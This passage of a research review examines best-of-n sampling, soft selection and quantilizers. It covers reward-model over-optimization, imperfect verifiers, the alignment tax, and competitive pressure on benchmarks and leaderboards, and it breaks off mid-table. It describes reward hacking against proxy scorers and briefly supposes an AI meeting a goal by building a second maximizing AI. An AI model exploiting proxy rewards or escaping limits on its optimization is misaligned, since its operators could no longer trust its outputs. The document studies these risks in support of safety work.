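With the Tulu-3 8B reward model, accuracy peaked at 64 samples and was 0.5 percentage points lower at 256. The confidence interval for that difference ran from a 2.2-point fall to a 1.2-point rise, so accuracy may not have dropped. With Skywork's 4-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy was still rising at 256 samples. Both results are consistent with accuracy staying nearly flat over a wide range of sample counts around its peak.

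The exception was a test in which the researchers showed Tulu only the answers and not the questions. Accuracy peaked at four samples and fell 6 points by 256 samples. The cause is unclear, because this test also changed the chat format. When they hid the question but kept the format, accuracy peaked later, at 96 samples, and did not drop significantly afterwards.

They then tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using public data with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth of proxy scores were at least as good as the average answer. The other six were all in code generation. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and was 5.9 points lower at 32. With three others, any selection made the results worse, and by 32 samples they had fallen by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

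The researchers chose a limit on n for each risky combination using half of the data and tested it on the other half. Compared with best-of-32, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points over all 65 combinations and 9.2 points over the six bad ones. Using more than the ideal strength therefore hardly matters for most proxies in this range, but it matters a great deal for a few, and a single rule such as "stop at 16" would be too strong for some of those.

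These results are weak evidence about larger n. Even a severe fault hardly affects accuracy until n approaches 1,000 if it is confined to the top 0.1% of proxy scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest n tested. They recommend limiting n to near the point where accuracy levels off, unless the proxy's errors have light tails and sampling takes little enough compute to justify pursuing the slow gains that remain.

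### Soft selection from many samples

A deployer can also draw many answers and moderate β instead of n. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested this in simulation on a robot policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They used 60 task cases with ten attempts at each. At every decision the policy proposed N short movement sequences, with N between 1 and 75. A verifier simulated each sequence and scored it on safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one.

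The researchers compared an accurate verifier with three flawed ones. One had random errors of about 10 centimetres in each coordinate of the objects' predicted positions. The other two simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The researchers measured safe completion, meaning the robot finished the task without violating a safety constraint.

With the accurate verifier, safe completion rose from 43.8% at N = 1 to about 50% at N = 5 and then stayed there, so five samples captured nearly the whole gain. With the flawed verifiers, taking the top scorer of 75, the highest strength tested, gave 47.0% on average. This was better than no selection, but it kept only about half of the accurate verifier's gain. The share of attempts with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed verifiers, compared with 4.5% with the accurate one.

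Khattar and colleagues then kept N at 75 and replaced hard selection with soft best-of-n at β = 0.5, 2, 8 and 16. The table gives safe completion at the β they highlighted for each error:

| Verifier error | No selection | Hard selection | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too responsive | 43.8% | 47.8% | 52.2% (β = 8) |
| Arm not responsive enough | 43.8% | 48.7% | 53.0% (β = 16) |
| Noisy object positions | 43.8% | 44.5% | 45.8% (β = 2) |

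Very soft selection, at β = 0.5, lost most of the gain under both errors in the arm's response, and the settings that worked best there were sharp. The researchers divided the scores by their typical spread before applying β, so at β = 8 a candidate scoring one spread above another was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen. Selection this sharp mostly picks at random among a few top candidates with nearly equal scores.

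The evidence for soft selection is only suggestive. With 600 attempts per setting, two equally good settings would often differ by two or three points by chance. The improvements were a little over four points, and that was for the best of several values of β. Oddly, soft selection with a flawed verifier also scored higher than hard selection with the accurate one (49.8%). That may be chance, or it may be because even the accurate verifier looked only five control steps ahead, so its score was still a proxy for finishing the task.

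### The best temperature depends on the judge

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, explain why an intermediate β can be best. In their model, the answer to each question is a number. The language model's guesses follow a bell curve with variance s², and a judge scores each guess by how close it is to the judge's preferred answer. The deployer draws k guesses and picks one by soft best-of-n with temperature T = 1/β, aiming to minimize the squared error of the selected guess.

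Let Δ_T be the distance from the true answer to the model's average guess, and Δ_R the distance from the judge's preferred answer to that average, each with its sign. For weak selection, where T is large compared with s², the best temperature is approximately

T = 4s²·(1 − 2/k)·(1 + Δ_R²/(s² + 2·Δ_T·Δ_R))

provided that k is more than 2 and s² + 2·Δ_T·Δ_R is positive. If Δ_T and the spread of the guesses stay the same, a judge whose preferred answer is further from the model's average usually calls for a higher temperature, and so for weaker selection.

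For example, suppose the model is right on average, and the judge prefers an answer three standard deviations away. With 50 guesses, the formula gives a best T of about 38s², which is close to no selection at all, and the squared error falls by less than 3%. If the deployer used hard selection with more and more guesses instead, the error would approach nine times its original value, because the winner would end up at the judge's preferred answer. With a judge this bad, even the best temperature reduces the error only slightly, and moderation mainly helps by avoiding the damage from hard selection.

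The formula is unreliable for good judges. If the judge's preferred answer is the true one, hard selection always returns the guess closest to the truth, so no positive temperature can beat it. Yet for large k the formula still gives a T between 4s² and 6s². Halder and Pehlevan show separately that with a perfect judge, the error under hard selection shrinks as 1/k², where k is the number of guesses. With an imperfect judge, the error levels off at the squared distance between the judge's preferred answer and the truth.

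They checked these predictions with language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored them from 0 to 10. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate temperature and an intermediate number of samples. When they gave the Mistral judge a more detailed prompt, which made it stronger, the best temperature fell but the best number of samples barely changed.

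The quality of the judge mattered more than the temperature. Selection with a specialized model that checks each step of the reasoning raised the Llama model's accuracy from 77% to 87%, while selection with a general-purpose judge added only 1%. Halder and Pehlevan describe the language-model experiments as qualitative support and do not use them to estimate the constants in the formula.

### What the last few percent are worth

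Because the curve is flat near its peak, a small overshoot barely lowers average quality. In the example with a peak at 1,000 samples, going to 2,000 would lose 0.3% of the gain. No ordinary evaluation would detect a loss that small. Even with 500 problems and 256 answers to each, Gui, Shao and colleagues could not tell whether accuracy with Tulu had fallen between 64 and 256 samples. A deployer near the peak therefore gets almost no warning from falling quality.

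This holds only if the peak is at a large n. If quality peaked at 10 samples, going to 100 would lose 37% of the gain under the same law, because a tenfold increase then covers a much larger part of the distance. The code-generation results above also peak at a small n. A deployer who assumes that overshooting does little harm, because it did little harm to a chatbot, could lose several points of accuracy on a coding tool.

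Overshooting can increase harm even when it reduces quality only slightly. Khattar and colleagues counted the decisions in which the robot's selected action violated a safety constraint although the noisy verifier had predicted no violation. They reused the same saved decisions and considered only candidates that the verifier rated safe. The count rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. A larger pool contains more unsafe actions that the verifier rates safe, so the deployer cannot use that verifier to filter them out.

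Best-of-n can make a harmful output at most n times more likely, so a deployer that accepts slightly lower quality can also get a much stronger guarantee against rare harms. Reducing n from 1,000 to 325 gives up 1% of the gain and cuts this limit by two thirds. Reducing it to 51 gives up 9% of the gain and cuts the limit by about 95%.

Moderation hurts deployers who compete for a prize that depends on small differences. Suppose that selection adds 6 points of accuracy on a benchmark at its peak, which is at 1,000 samples. A deployer using 11 samples gets 4.5 of those points, and one using 51 gets about 5.5. Half a point is a small loss for a user, but it can decide which of two similar products ranks higher. The loss may also be much larger than the law implies on tasks where the base model rarely produces a correct answer, since a small pool may contain no correct answer.

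Weaker optimization is at the greatest disadvantage when competitors are compared on the proxy itself. If two deployers use the same base model and proxy, the one that draws m samples beats the one that draws n with probability m/(m + n), for the same reason that best-of-n beats a single base sample n/(n + 1) of the time. Best-of-1,000 outscores best-of-51 about 95% of the time, although their average true quality differs by only 9% of the peak gain. Best-of-10,000 outscores best-of-1,000 about 91% of the time, although its answers are worse on average.

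## The argument that mild optimization cannot compete

Giving up the last few percent of a gain rarely ruins a product. A stronger worry is that limiting strength costs a deployer nearly all of the gain on the most valuable tasks, because the answers customers would pay most for are ones the base model almost never writes. The argument has four premises:

1. Valuable outputs are rare under the base model. Call their combined probability p.
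2. Reaching them reliably takes about ln(1/p) nats of KL divergence.
3. That much divergence exceeds the safe level.
4. Rivals who go there anyway win.

If all four are true, mild optimization cannot compete. Mild (or soft) optimization means pursuing a goal without pushing it as far as possible. The wiki entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints the car and stops. Setting a target score is not enough to produce this behaviour. If the AI may carry out any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, an extreme plan with a 99.999999% chance also qualifies, and so may a plan to build a second AI that maximizes. A cap on n or on KL divergence instead limits how narrowly the search selects.

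### The alignment tax and the kinds of contest

AI safety researchers call the performance, money or time that a developer gives up by choosing the safer method the alignment tax. The tax is 0% if the safe system can do everything the unsafe one does with the same time and money, and 100% if the unsafe system can do things that the safe one cannot, however much time or money its developer adds. Stopping optimization a little short of the peak in average quality is a tax of a few percent, but the four premises imply a tax close to 100% on the tasks they cover.

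How much a given tax matters depends on what developers are competing on. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs about as little to build and run, and date-competitive if its developer can finish it about as soon. A low n hurts only performance, since it makes each answer cheaper and a deployer can change n without training a new model.

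Kokotajlo sketches three futures, as illustrations rather than forecasts, to show that the kind of AI that wins depends on the kind of competition. If AI systems gradually take over the world economy over decades, the most successful designs combine high performance with low cost. If a few powerful factions spend a decade outmanoeuvring each other, the quality of their AI advisers matters far more than the price. If one project's AI starts improving itself rapidly, the first project to reach that level wins, and a system twice as capable at half the price loses if it arrives 100 days later. The claim that systems that optimize harder win fits the struggle between factions best and the race to a fixed level of capability worst.

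### What a quantilizer can guarantee

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known formal proposal for limiting optimization. Her paper on quantilizers, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts with an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A q-quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by proxy reward and draws at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer returns a random output from the top 10%. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's main results. A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If outputs also carry a hidden cost that the proxy misses and that averages k under the base distribution, the quantilizer's average hidden cost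 is therefore at most k/q. It reaches k/q when all the cost lies in outputs that became 1/q times as likely.

Best-of-10 sampling and a 0.1-quantilizer can each make an output at most ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The quantilizer's KL divergence from that distribution is larger, at ln(1/q) or 2.3 nats compared with 1.4, because it always returns an output from the top tenth, while best-of-10 returns one from below the top tenth about a third of the time.

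The nats in the argument come from the same formula. If valuable outputs make up a fraction p of what the base model writes, and the proxy ranks them at the top, a quantilizer needs q = p to return a valuable output every time. This takes ln(1/p) nats and raises the ceiling on hidden harm to k/p. A limit on harm that allows best-of-n at most 100 samples also keeps q at 0.01 or above. The deployer can then reliably get outputs from the top 1%, but would get a one-in-a-million output only once in 10,000 tries.

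Taylor also proved that no strategy can guarantee more. If a strategy makes some output 1/q times as likely, the hidden cost could lie entirely on that output. The guarantee assumes that hidden reward (the part of true reward that the proxy leaves out) has an upper limit and can otherwise be arbitrarily bad. Carey worked out what happens under other assumptions:

| Hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
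|---|---|
| Has an upper limit but no lower limit | A quantilizer |
| Has a lower limit but no upper limit | Full optimization or plain imitation, depending on the numbers |
| Has no limit in either direction | Plain imitation |

Imitation here means sampling from the base distribution, which in Carey's setting consists of human demonstrations. The argument for hard optimization is strongest in the middle row, because the worst possible loss is fixed and a deployer may as well take the highest proxy reward available. The argument for mild optimization depends on there being rare outputs that could be far worse than the base model's usual mistakes.

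Even in the first row, the best quantilizer may be one that does no optimization (q = 1). If hidden reward is never positive, the guaranteed true reward is the average proxy reward minus k/q. Moving from q = 1 to q = 0.5 increases the subtracted term by k, so it improves the guarantee only if the average proxy reward rises by more than k.

Carey then tested quantilizers in three simple games with deliberately bad proxies. A car between two hills earned reward for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish line. A hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a pinball player could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Quantilizers trained on human-produced trajectories beat a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy in all three games. The 0.01-quantilizer also clearly outperformed imitation with the hopping robot,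 but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game with a theoretical guarantee. These results support mild optimization over maximizing a bad proxy, but not the claim that it reliably improves on no optimization.

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) tried to remove the arbitrary choice of q. The deployer tests the proxy on ordinary cases and calculates an upper bound on its average error. The algorithm then picks the distribution of outputs with the highest worst-case value across all true rewards consistent with that bound, so a more reliable proxy permits stronger selection. In Gillen's toy examples, the best distribution was sometimes a quantilizer and sometimes left out the very top of the ranking, where the proxy was too noisy.

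Such bounds can be very loose. Gillen cites one that limits the error of a handwritten-digit classifier to about 16%, when the estimated true error is 1.8%. If a deployer using a quantilizer overestimates k ninefold, 1/q has to be nine times smaller to keep the same limit on harm, which reduces the allowed optimization by 2.2 nats. Part of the alignment tax therefore comes from not knowing the safe level, and better measurement would reduce that part without reducing safety.

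Gillen's section on competitive planning covers long tasks, where an agent cannot sample a whole plan at once. Quantilizing each of ten steps separately at q = 0.1 would raise the ceiling for the whole plan to 10^10. Gillen suggests sampling each step conditional on the earlier ones, so that the ceiling applies to the plan as a whole. A commenter objected that individually likely steps can still form a very unlikely plan, and that exact ways of splitting a plan into steps are rare. Gillen agreed that this might be hard and hoped that sampling techniques could correct an approximate split.

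Gillen concedes that the method requires very high certainty about what people value before it allows strong optimization, and that its limits will be "tempting to bypass". Another commenter described the competitive problem more specifically, arguing that a little more optimization will always bring a little more gain and do little extra damage, until someone notices too late that the total has crossed a threshold. Gillen replied that a calculated limit might be less tempting to adjust than one chosen by hand. The method was intended for an alignment research assistant that works on bounded tasks, and such an assistant can be useful without beating an unlimited optimizer.

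### How rare valuable outputs are

The probability p that matters to the deployer is the combined probability of all the answers that are good enough. If one draft in five is good enough, p is 0.2, even though any particular long draft, good or mediocre, has a tiny probability under the base model. Confusing these two probabilities can make the premise that valuable outputs are rare look stronger than it is.

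Suppose that the deployer can always recognize a good answer. All n independent draws fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 0.2, ten samples succeed 89% of the time. At p = 0.01, ten samples succeed only 10% of the time, and 100 samples succeed 63% of the time. The strength needed for reliable success rises steeply as good answers become rarer:

| p | KL divergence needed to succeed every time (nats) | Samples needed to succeed 90% of the time |
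|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 230 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 23,025 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 2.3 million |

The middle column, ln(1/p), overstates the drift of a deployer who accepts some failures. With p = 0.01 and 100 samples, selection raises the share of good answers from 1% to 63% with a drift of 2.3 nats, half the 4.6 nats needed for certainty. This drift is also below the 3.6 nats given by the usual best-of-100 formula, because a verifier that only marks answers right or wrong leaves many ties, which the deployer breaks at random.

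Whether these amounts are too large depends on the proxy. If quality peaks at 1,000 samples, or 5.9 nats, a deployer can stay below the peak and reach one-in-a-hundred answers with certainty, but not one-in-ten-thousand answers. With the reward model whose accuracy on code peaked at two samples, a deployer cannot reach even p = 0.2 without passing the peak. For a reasonably good proxy, the argument applies to answers much rarer than one in a hundred.

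The formula is also misleading when p is averaged over easy and hard problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The model's average success rate was 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. A deployer using a small n would solve most of the other problems but almost none of those 44.

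In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how well repeated sampling works on tasks with checkable answers. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, which is the success rate a deployer with a perfect verifier would achieve. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on grade-school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests, and up to 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub.

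Their results show how much performance a deployer gives up by drawing few samples. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming contests with 10,000 samples. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. Coverage often grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Brown and colleagues modeled coverage c after n samples as c ≈ exp(a·n^b), where a and b are constants that depend on the model and task and are unrelated to those in the over-optimization law.

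Coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57% for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, but only the final answer is checked, so many of its successes were probably lucky guesses. On programming contests, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 tries. More sampling cannot help when p, the chance that one sample succeeds, is effectively zero, and in that case a reckless rival gains no advantage over a cautious one.

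Stronger systems show the same uneven pattern. Iyengar examined 175 systems with submitted results on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of these issues, 26 were resolved by none of the systems and 67 by fewer than 5% of them. The results come from single attempts by different systems, so they do not give p for any one model, but they suggest that rare successes are concentrated in a minority of tasks. Mixing models also removes little of the difficulty. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B correlated at 0.80 across problems. Splitting the samples between the two added 1.6 percentage points of coverage, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

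### When a hard search is safe

The premise that the necessary strength exceeds the safe level depends on how the deployer checks answers. A proof checker that accepts only valid proofs, such as the Lean checker Brown and colleagues used for formal mathematics problems, is close to a perfect verifier. With a perfect verifier, another sample can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse, so correctness doesn't fall as n grows, and a high n is safe in the first sense of a safe level. The limit on other harms still matters, because a correct program can do damage that the verifier doesn't check for.

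Most verifiers make mistakes. Let τ be the chance that a verifier accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. One sample is both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the deployer returns a random accepted answer, or nothing when the verifier accepts none, Iyengar proves that the chance of returning a right answer is

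(a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^n)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts something, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are right, and more samples do nothing to change it. With p = 0.01, a verifier that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones has a/s = 0.01/0.0199, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong however many the deployer draws:

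| Samples | Right, perfect verifier | Right, imperfect verifier | Wrong, imperfect verifier | Nothing accepted, imperfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With an imperfect verifier, success never falls as n rises, but it has a ceiling. The success of best-of-n with a reward model can peak and then fall, and Iyengar shows that it converges to the share of right answers among those with the highest scores. Selecting by one combined score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, depending on n, but only about 43% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Choosing at random among the answers that a single language-model judge accepted did better on GPQA, at 46% to 49%.

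An imperfect verifier does little harm when n is small. Iyengar proves that its mistakes on wrong answers lower the probability of success by at most n times the average f. With f at 1% and five samples, the loss is at most 5 percentage points compared with a verifier that accepts the same right answers and no wrong ones. Strong selection needs a much more accurate verifier than mild selection does, so a rival who raises n without improving the verifier gains less than the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n implies.

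Asking more judges does not always improve the verifier. Iyengar used accept-or-reject judgments from eight language models and compared one judge's verdict with the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen judges. On GPQA, using nine calls raised success by 4.8 points at 64 samples. On the 500 MATH problems, it changed almost nothing, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote repeats a mistake that most judges share.

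A strict verifier can even hurt a deployer who makes few attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, software agents resolved 32.5% of the issues with one attempt. When Iyengar discarded every attempt that a language-model verifier rated below 0.5, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's proposed planning method used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one from four attempts on.

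Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the strongest case that high n is a mistake even for the deployer. They tested language models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and drew at least 200 programs per task from each model. The benchmark's original unit tests were the verifier, and HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests, determined whether an accepted program was correct. For each limit K on attempts, the deployer submitted the first program that passed the original tests. A correct submission earned 1 point and no submission earned 0. The penalty for an incorrect one was set at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points.

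The best K was often below 10, even though the calculation treated computing as free. With a penalty of 4 points, it was at most 5 for all four models in the main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best K was zero, meaning that a deployer should not use the model for the task. Some models had a much higher best K, especially with low penalties. Wrongly accepted programs became common much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command families than for Llama-3.1-70B, and the researchers could not find an intuitive reason.

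A limit above zero arises because tasks differ in difficulty. If all tasks were equally hard, a/s would be the same for every accepted program, and a deployer should either sample until something passed or not start. With mixed tasks, the first few attempts mostly solve the easy ones. Later attempts matter only on the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.001, with f at 1% and a penalty of 1 point. About 99% of accepted programs are then correct on the easy half and 9% on the hard half, and the best limit is six attempts.

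These low numbers depend on the penalty. With no penalty, more attempts never lower the score, since another attempt can only turn a non-submission into a submission. Stroebl and colleagues do not estimate the penalty in any real deployment, but say it could far exceed the benefit where a bug creates a security hole. A deployer whose customers never notice wrong answers, or who competes on a test that gives no credit for abstaining, has no self-interested reason to stop at five attempts.

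The accepted but wrong programs also followed naming, commenting and length guidelines less well than the correct programs did. A manual review of ten of them found logical errors, unhandled cases such as an empty list, and code too slow for large inputs. The original tests missed all of these faults, so a deployer relying on those tests would not have seen them.

### When the harder search wins

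The last premise is that a rival who optimizes harder wins. With a perfect verifier, the advantage depends on p and is large only in a middle range. The table compares a deployer who draws ten samples with a rival who draws 100:

| p | Ten samples | 100 samples | Rival's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 100% | 11 |
| 0.025 | 22% | 92% | 70 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% | 54 |
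| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 9 |

When good answers are common, ten samples nearly always include one. When they are extremely rare, neither deployer finds them often, although the rival could restore a large lead by drawing thousands more samples. An imperfect verifier shrinks the rival's lead. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, the lead at p = 0.01 falls from 54 points to about 34, and the rival returns wrong answers 43% of the time, compared with 9% for the mild deployer.

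A better base model reduces the optimization strength needed for a given success rate. If an upgrade raises p from 0.01 to 0.05, the number of samples needed for 90% success falls from 230 to 45, and at p = 0.2 it is 11. Brown and colleagues found that the coverage curves of models from the same family, plotted against the logarithm of n, had nearly the same shape and differed mainly by a sideways shift. A better model therefore reaches a given coverage with a fraction of the samples, and that fraction is roughly the same at every level of coverage. A mild deployer can close the gap to a reckless rival by using a better model, if one is available.

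The rival can upgrade its base model too. Both deployers then succeed more often on the old tasks, and the rival's lead there shrinks, but customers may begin to expect models to do harder tasks, where p is again around 1%. Better base models therefore weaken the argument for any fixed set of tasks, but leave it mostly intact if deployers keep competing on the hardest tasks models can do.

Evidence conflicts on whether repeated sampling can make up for a weaker base model. Brown and colleagues found that, with the same agent software on SWE-bench Lite, five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the issues, compared with 24.0% for one attempt by GPT-4o and 26.7% for one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five attempts also cost less than a third as much. Stroebl and colleagues found that, on their programming tasks, some weaker models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with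 unlimited samples. The weaker model cannot catch up if its accepted answers are right less often than the stronger model's single attempts.

The difference comes from the verifiers. Brown and colleagues counted an issue as solved if any attempt passed the tests that also served as the grade, so selection could be wrong only if the grade was wrong too. Stroebl and colleagues selected with weak tests and graded with strong ones, which is closer to the situation of a company that has no definitive way to check its outputs. Their result favours a mild deployer with a good model over a reckless rival with a poor one, but it gives the mild deployer no protection against a rival with an equally good model, a better verifier and more samples.

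The verifier also needs checking again after a model upgrade. Iyengar found that wrong programs passed HumanEval's original tests more often when a more capable model wrote them, from 1.5% of the time for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 88% of its accepted programs are right. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its accepted programs are right. With reward models, Iyengar could remove the difference in how often wrong answers pass by raising the passing score for the stronger model, but a deployer cannot do this with tests that only pass or fail.

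Some contests reward only reaching a required level. If a customer will buy any tool that solves at least 85% of its routine tickets, and p is 0.2 on every ticket, ten samples are enough, and a rival that solves 100% wins no extra business. In Kokotajlo's example of an AI that begins to improve itself rapidly, a safer method with lower performance loses nothing as long as it is good enough to start the process. Mild optimization can compete in such a contest if it can reach the required level, and fails completely if it can't.

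Kokotajlo also considers a general form of the argument, that some unaligned rival will always cut corners and so outcompete every careful system. He thinks the gains from cutting corners may be small, and would then matter only if competition on cost and performance were extremely intense. He adds that such competition may be most likely in long contests where it hardly matters when a system arrives, because small differences in performance and cost then have time to outweigh luck.

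## Competition for benchmark and leaderboard rank

A leaderboard has no passing mark, so a deployer whose model already does well can still gain from scoring half a point more. The Interconnects essay *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025) describes benchmarks as the headline item that gets organizations to consider a model. Trae, which makes a coding tool, claimed first place in the headline when it published its result on SWE-bench Verified.

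A deployer can raise a score by selection by drawing more answers to each question, improving the rule that picks one of them, or building many versions of a model and publishing only the one that scores best.

### More samples per question

In December 2024, OpenAI had ARC Prize test a preview of its o3 model. The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to test whether a system can adapt to unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two settings that OpenAI chose, 6 and 1,024 samples per task.

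On 100 private tasks, the score was 75.7% with 6 samples and 87.5% with 1,024, an average gain of about 1.6 points per doubling. Samples averaged about 55,000 tokens in both runs, so the number of samples was the main difference. On 400 public tasks, the score rose from 82.8% to 91.5%. The extra samples eliminated about half of the failures in both sets.

At the prices ARC Prize used, gaining these points raised the cost per private task from $26 to $4,560, or about $38,000 for each additional task solved. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

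OpenAI did not disclose how it turned many samples into one answer. ARC Prize presumes that some evaluator model guided the search. If OpenAI used best-of-n with a learned scorer, the two settings would correspond to about 1 and 5.9 nats of drift from the base model. If it used a majority vote, the drift could have been much smaller.

Extra samples also account for only a small part of o3's lead over earlier models. GPT-4o scored 5%, and ARC Prize argues that no amount of extra computing would have brought GPT-4 to o3's level.

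### Picking by scorer or by vote

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two SWE-bench Verified scores for each of its main 2025 coding models. According to *Introducing Claude 4*, it obtained the higher, "high compute" score by sampling several attempts at each issue in parallel, discarding patches that broke the tests visible in the repository, and using an internal scoring model to choose the best of the rest. The selection did not use the hidden tests that determine the benchmark score. Anthropic used the same procedure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It did not say how many attempts it sampled for either Claude 4 model or for Sonnet 4.5.

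| Model and benchmark | Weaker setting | Stronger setting | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1 private tasks | 75.7% (6 samples) | 87.5% (1,024 samples) | 11.8 |
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1 public tasks | 82.8% (6 samples) | 91.5% (1,024 samples) | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4, SWE-bench Verified | 72.5% (standard) | 79.4% (high compute) | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-bench Verified | 72.7% (standard) | 80.2% (high compute) | 7.5 |
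| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% (standard) | 82.0% (high compute) | 4.8 |

Selection raised Anthropic's score more than a new model did. Moving from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 added 4.5 points at the standard setting, while selection added 7.5 points to Sonnet 4, so the older model with selection outscored the newer one without it. The comparison is rough because Anthropic also changed the prompt and gave the newer model a large reasoning budget.

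The scoring model is a proxy reward, and the hidden tests are much closer to true reward. If Anthropic drew so many attempts that the scoring model began to favour bad patches, the benchmark score would fall and the company would notice. Competition on such a benchmark therefore pushes a deployer up to the hacking threshold but gives it no reason to go further. If harm that the hidden tests do not measure becomes unacceptable at a lower optimization strength, competition can still push the deployer past that point.

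Majority voting needs no scorer, because the deployer draws many answers and returns the most common one. If a question has one plausible wrong answer and the model gets it right 60% of the time, a vote among 9 samples is right 73% of the time and a vote among 25 is right 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes lower accuracy to 27% and 15%. With enough samples, voting almost always returns the model's most likely answer. If that answer has a 40% chance in a single sample, voting can shift the distribution of final answers by at most ln(1/0.4), or about 0.9 nats of KL divergence.

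A scorer can pick a correct answer that appeared only once in 100 samples. Drawing more samples therefore helps more with a scorer than with majority voting, but a scorer also allows reward hacking. In Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using compute equivalent to 256 samples and a learned scorer. Accuracy kept improving beyond the point where majority voting stopped helping.

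Developers also compared their models with rivals that had used different settings. On the hardest version of GPQA, which has 198 questions, *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* compares Claude's 84.8% with 84.6% for xAI's Grok 3 beta, which took a majority vote among 64 tries. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 79.7% at high reasoning effort. Claude's lead over Grok was less than half a question, so a change in the number of samples could easily reverse their order.

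### Publishing the best of many models

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A provider that privately tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best one is running best-of-n on whole models, with visitors' votes as the proxy reward.

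Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some providers were doing this. They sampled comparisons on the site from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 when counting Arena's separate image leaderboard. They found no private models from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

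The researchers also point to circumstantial evidence from November 2024, when a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. They think it unlikely that Google could have led twice in a week without testing several variants at once.

Private testing can raise a published score even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose that all the variants are equally good and that each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating then overstates the model's quality by the following amounts on average:

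| Variants tested | Average overstatement (points) |
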